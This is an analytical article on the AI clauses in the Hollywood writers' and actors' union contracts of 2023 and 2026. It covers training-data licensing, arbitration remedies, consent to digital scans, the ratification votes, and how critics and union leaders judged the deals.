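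Guild members approved a new contract on 24 April 2026, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) amends only paragraph G of Article 72, so writers will have no equivalent of the performers' new test before their contract expires on 1 May 2030.

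| What the studio uses | Owed under the 2023 contract | Main change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI script, no writer employed | No fee and no specific notice | None |
| AI script that a guild writer reworks | Disclosure and the full screenplay minimum | Higher minimum rates only |
| AI figure with an AI voice in a human role | Notice and bargaining, with payment "if any" | "Significant additional value" test and potentially higher damages |
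| AI figure voiced by an actor | The voice actor's pay | Still outside the definition of a synthetic |

### Who controls the training data?

SAG-AFTRA objected that Norwood's makers had used performers' work without permission, but its own 2023 contract gave it little control over studios' AI training. The producers agreed only to meet the union regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for footage and sound used to train AI to create synthetic performers. The promise covered both new recordings and those made under earlier contracts. It did not cover training for other purposes, such as generating landscapes, or require performers' consent. SAG-AFTRA said in *Board Approves Commercials Contracts* that its 2025 advertising agreements included its "first restrictions" on training AI with performers' work, which implies that the 2023 studio contract had none.

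The WGA had demanded a ban on AI training but instead got paragraph F, which leaves the legal question open and reserves each side's rights. In the paragraph's one example, writers who have kept reserved rights under Article 16.B, which covers television, may argue that training AI on their scripts falls within those rights. The guild may make the argument for them. Paragraph F prevents a studio from claiming that writers gave up this argument by signing the contract, but it doesn't establish that the argument is right.

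In a December 2024 letter, the guild urged the major studios to take legal action against technology companies that had trained AI on its members' work. It argued that the MBA requires the studios to hold certain reserved rights in trust for writers, and therefore to protect those rights. Paragraph F is limited in practice because the studios, which own the copyright in most of the scripts and are the obvious parties to sue, can also profit by licensing the same scripts to AI companies.

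The 2026 contracts address those licences in nearly identical terms. A company must notify the union in writing if it licenses covered work to an unaffiliated business, for payment, to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. The covered work is scripts for the WGA and recorded performances for SAG-AFTRA. If the union asks, the company must meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

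A studio that sells the maker of a public video generator access to its film library would therefore have to inform both unions. These clauses would not require notice if the studio trained an in-house model on the same library, gave the films to a sister company, or licensed them for a tool never offered to the public. The duty arises when the studio "grants" a licence, so the unions may learn of the deal only after it is signed. Neither union can insist on a share of the money.

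The writers kept paragraph F alongside the new duty, so a writer with reserved rights may still claim that the studio had no right to sell the work for training. Performers will usually find a similar claim harder to make because the studio owns the footage of them.

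## Can the terms be enforced, and which union was judged to have done better?

A writer or performer who thinks a studio has broken the AI terms must usually take the claim to an arbitrator rather than a judge. The two contracts differ in what the arbitrator can order.

### What an arbitrator can order

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 memorandum sends claims about replicas, altered performances and synthetic performers to arbitration, with remedies "limited to monetary damages". An arbitrator therefore cannot make a studio delete a scan, cut a scene or withdraw a film. In Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Contract Falls Short on AI* (2023), Kate Bond, an actor and strike captain, warned that a studio could use a likeness without consent, pay the damages and carry on.

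Her worry is realistic for performers on minimum rates. If a studio uses a replica for four days' work without permission and the arbitrator awards four days' pay at the minimum, the studio pays exactly what it would have owed with permission. The memorandum doesn't set damages at that level, so a performer could argue for more, and a star with a high daily rate would.

Article 72 has no clause on remedies, so the general rules of the 2020 MBA apply. Under the WGA's text, any alleged breach can go to arbitration, usually after representatives of both sides have tried to settle it. The arbitrator may make "any appropriate award" that the MBA permits but may not extend the agreement's express terms. This restriction would hurt a writer who relied on the guild's broad description of the duty to disclose AI material. The rules also cap arbitration awards for pay owed under a writer's own contract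 at $400,000, far above the minimums that Article 72 protects.

Writers have stronger remedies over credit, and the performers' AI terms contain nothing comparable. A guild committee settles disputes between writers over script credit, normally within 21 business days, and the WGA's 2023 memorandum makes its decision final for both the company and the writers. If a company breaks the credit rules, an outside arbitrator can take up the case within days and order the company to redo the film's titles, withdraw advertising or pay damages.

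A guild committee also rules first on whether a company supplied material that exempts it from the additional fee for a screenplay written without source material. Either side can reject that ruling and go to ordinary arbitration.

Ordinary cases are slow. According to the WGA's pamphlet on arbitration, nearly all hearings take place within 18 months, and a decision can take up to six months more. Most cases settle. The guild has strong leverage over a company that refuses to arbitrate or ignores an award, because it can forbid its members to work for that company.

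### How would a union find out?

Performers may recognise their own faces on screen, but a writer who receives an outline usually can't tell whether an executive or ChatGPT wrote it, and so depends on the company's honesty. The time limits on claims also favour a company that hides the source. Under the 2020 rules, the guild must start a film claim within 18 months of learning the facts, and a television claim within two years. Both must also start within four years of the events, which is less time than some scripts spend in development.

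Both unions can ask each company for a meeting at least twice a year about its use of generative AI, subject to confidentiality agreements. A union might therefore learn of a practice and be unable to warn its members. Only the Writers Guild's clause expressly preserves the union's right to request information under the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on collective bargaining. SAG-AFTRA probably loses little without such wording, since the right comes from the statute, but the wording prevents a company from arguing that the meetings replaced that right.

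SAG-AFTRA told members in its FAQs that it had talked to companies offering to track digital replicas, and that many of these companies had no viable business model until recently. Tracking would help least with synthetic performers. Melissa Medína, a voice actor who had worked in technology, asked in The New Republic how the union could bring a claim over a face blended from several actors if nobody could recognize the original features. Satu Runa, an actor and director, feared in the same article that there would be too many grievances for the union to handle.

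The public may hear little about how arbitrators interpret the writers' terms, because the MBA closes hearings to outsiders and treats the proceedings as privileged. If a studio lost a case over an undisclosed AI draft, for example, other writers might not learn much about it from the press.

### What the 2023 votes measured

About 99% of the writers who voted approved their contract, and more than three-quarters of members voted, according to The New Republic. SAG-AFTRA (2023) reported that 78.33% of voting performers approved theirs, on a turnout of 38.15%, after the union's national board had backed the deal by 86% to 14%. Roughly 30% of eligible performers therefore voted yes, compared with about three-quarters of writers.

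The gap in turnout is weak evidence of how members viewed the AI terms. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, and only 14% qualify for the union's health insurance, so many had little direct stake in a studio contract. Nicole Cyrille, a non-voting member of the negotiating committee, told The New Republic that turnout was well above that of recent contract votes and that a similar share had voted no.

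Members also could not vote on the AI terms separately. The performers' package included pay rises, streaming bonuses and benefit contributions that the union valued at $1.014 billion. The union also warned that the AMPTP might withdraw concessions after a no vote. Performers would then have returned to the 2020 terms without the right to arbitrate new claims, unless a producer had separately agreed to arbitration. A performer who disliked the AI clauses therefore had good reasons to vote yes. A no vote might also have been about money. Bond, for example, objected to the residuals as well as the AI terms.

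Many performers also had to judge the AI clauses from a summary. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) reported complaints, just after voting opened, that members had not seen the full contract. Negotiators replied that unions commonly release a summary first because the two sides are still finishing the text. The full text mattered for the AI clauses because so much in them depends on exceptions and definitions.

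### The case against the performers' deal

SAG-AFTRA's own AI adviser, the actor and film-maker Justine Bateman, opposed the agreement. In TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions*, she said members should approve it only "if they don't want to work anymore" and complained that the leadership had not taken her guidance. In Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members* (2023), she compared the union's acceptance of generative AI and replicas to approval of non-union actors. She also argued that crews would lose work, since a film without human actors needs no set.

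The comparison with non-union actors has some merit, because a union's bargaining power depends on employers needing its members. But the 2023 clause did not allow studios to do anything that was previously forbidden. SAG-AFTRA answered that without the clause, companies could have used synthetic performers without telling anyone. Bateman's objection is stronger as a complaint that the union should have demanded a ban.

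The union replied partly on legal grounds, saying that federal labour law limits bargaining to "mandatory" subjects, which affect wages, hours and working conditions, and "permissive" ones, which both sides must agree to discuss. It admitted that the line between the two was unclear for AI. But *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (Reynolds, 2023) recounts that in January 2023 SAG-AFTRA had taken the position that the right to simulate an actor's performance was a mandatory subject. On that view, the law did not greatly hinder the union from demanding very strict limits, at least on replicas. The union also said it had wanted guardrails rather than a ban.

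Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told a panel at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI. He conceded that the protections were imperfect, but said that the union had used all its leverage and would have gained no more by staying on strike, a claim that can be neither proved nor disproved.

### Is consent real if refusing costs the job?

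Sara Cravens, a voice actor, objected that if she refused to let a producer replicate her voice, the job would go to someone who agreed. She asked why the contract didn't forbid producers from making consent a condition of employment. Shaan Sharma, a national board member who voted against the deal, told the Los Angeles Times that "consent at the time of employment isn't consent" but coercion.

SAG-AFTRA concedes that a performer who refuses a scan can lose the job. Sharma's conclusion goes a little too far, because consent given at hiring is limited, and even a performer who agrees under pressure does not grant a permanent right to copy them. But a performer who needs the work has very little choice about being scanned for that film.

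The writers have something close to the rule Cravens wanted. A writer can accept a job and decline to use ChatGPT, but cannot decline to rewrite an AI draft. A performer, by contrast, can lose a role for declining a scan.

Other criticisms concerned who would lose work first. Medína argued that synthetic performers most threatened working actors whom audiences don't recognise, many of them people of color. Miriam Blanco, a disabled actor, feared companies would use AI as a shortcut to the appearance of representation, and Bond thought a producer could generate a diverse-looking character instead of hiring anyone. The contract allows the twice-yearly meetings to cover efforts to reduce bias in AI but sets no rule about such casting. Blanco still felt "pretty positive" about the deal as a whole and said the union could have come away with a lot less.

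### How the union's leaders and outside lawyers defended it

Fran Drescher, SAG-AFTRA's president, called the terms the most progressive AI protections ever written. She dismissed opponents as "naysayers" and answered Bateman's complaint about crews by telling members "nobody was thrown under the bus", according to Screen Daily. Neither remark addressed the objections to the text. She made a better argument at a *Washington Post* event, where she said that without language on the page for the union to improve on, "there's nowhere to start to build".

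Some outsiders also viewed the terms favourably. Dan Jasnow, a partner at the law firm ArentFox Schiff, told Hyperallergic that both sides had reason to be proud, and described the terms as some of the first enforceable industry-wide rules for AI. His firm advises businesses that use generative AI, so he was not speaking as an advocate for performers. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* compared the deal with what it said the studios had wanted, which was to scan background performers for half a day's pay and then use the copies for any purpose. By that comparison the performers had gained a great deal, whereas Bateman and Bond judged the contract by the jobs that studios could still eliminate.

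### Did the writers do better?

The New Republic judged that the writers' contract had "much stronger" AI protections because it states that AI is not a writer and bars companies from requiring writers to use it. Bond made a similar contrast in Truthdig, saying that the writers had entered negotiations with the explicit position that "writers are people," while the performers' contract contained no such statement.

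The statement about AI is the weaker reason, because it added little to the earlier MBA. The guaranteed fee for reworking an AI screenplay would have been a better reason, since no writer has to bargain for it. But the performers did better on complete replacement, because only they won a right to notice and bargaining. The New Republic doesn't consider that point, but it warns that the unions are hard to compare because SAG-AFTRA is over 13 times as large and represents many more kinds of work.

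Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) calls the writers' result a "remarkable victory" and a precedent for workers elsewhere. It draws on interviews with Hollywood writers and explains their fears well. But it goes too far in saying that writers decide whether and how to use generative AI, since a company can refuse to let them use it and can also use it itself.

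In a Brookings interview, Danny Tolli, a television writer and co-executive producer, worried that AI would produce the ideas and scripts and that studios would hire people only to polish and rewrite them. "We won't be writers anymore," he said. Article 72 protects the fee and credit of someone in that position, but it does not make the work more creative.

*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from the labour-relations newsletter LRI Online, was more sceptical, arguing that the outcome was not necessarily a union win because studios wanted human writers involved anyway. The US Copyright Office did not consider AI-generated material copyrightable, so studios needed enough human work in a script to own it.

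Copyright probably made the studios more willing to agree, but it can't explain the much higher fee that Article 72 sets. Copyright law does not require that fee, and a studio that wanted only a human contribution could have got it for the ordinary rewrite fee. Copyright law also does not protect the writer's claim to separated rights. The newsletter also suggested that a human must rewrite any AI first draft, which the contract does not require.

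### Second thoughts in 2026

Crabtree-Ireland had defended the 2023 terms as the best available. Before the 2026 settlement, he made clear he would not accept any deal unless the studios conceded more on AI, according to The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026). The two positions are compatible. Drescher had promised in 2023 that the union would come back for more, and the later contract fulfilled that promise, though performers who worked in the meantime had only the weaker rules.

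The 2026 changes addressed some critics' concerns better than others. Medína had complained that the contract barely covered where studios would keep performers' data, and producers now have to restrict access to replicas. Bond's fear that studios would treat damages as an ordinary cost may have influenced the rules for synthetic performers, or the union at least came to share it. TheWrap reported that damages under those rules no longer have to match what a human would have earned. The changes did much less to meet Cravens's objections. A producer now needs a business reason to request a scan but can still make it a condition of the job.

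Members of both unions approved their 2026 contracts by similar margins, 90.38% for the writers and 91.42% for the performers. Since 2023, support had fallen by nearly nine percentage points among writers, who gained little on AI except notice of some training licences, and had risen by about 13 points among performers, whose AI terms improved much more. AI may have contributed to both changes, but members again voted on whole contracts, including pay and benefits, rather than on AI separately.
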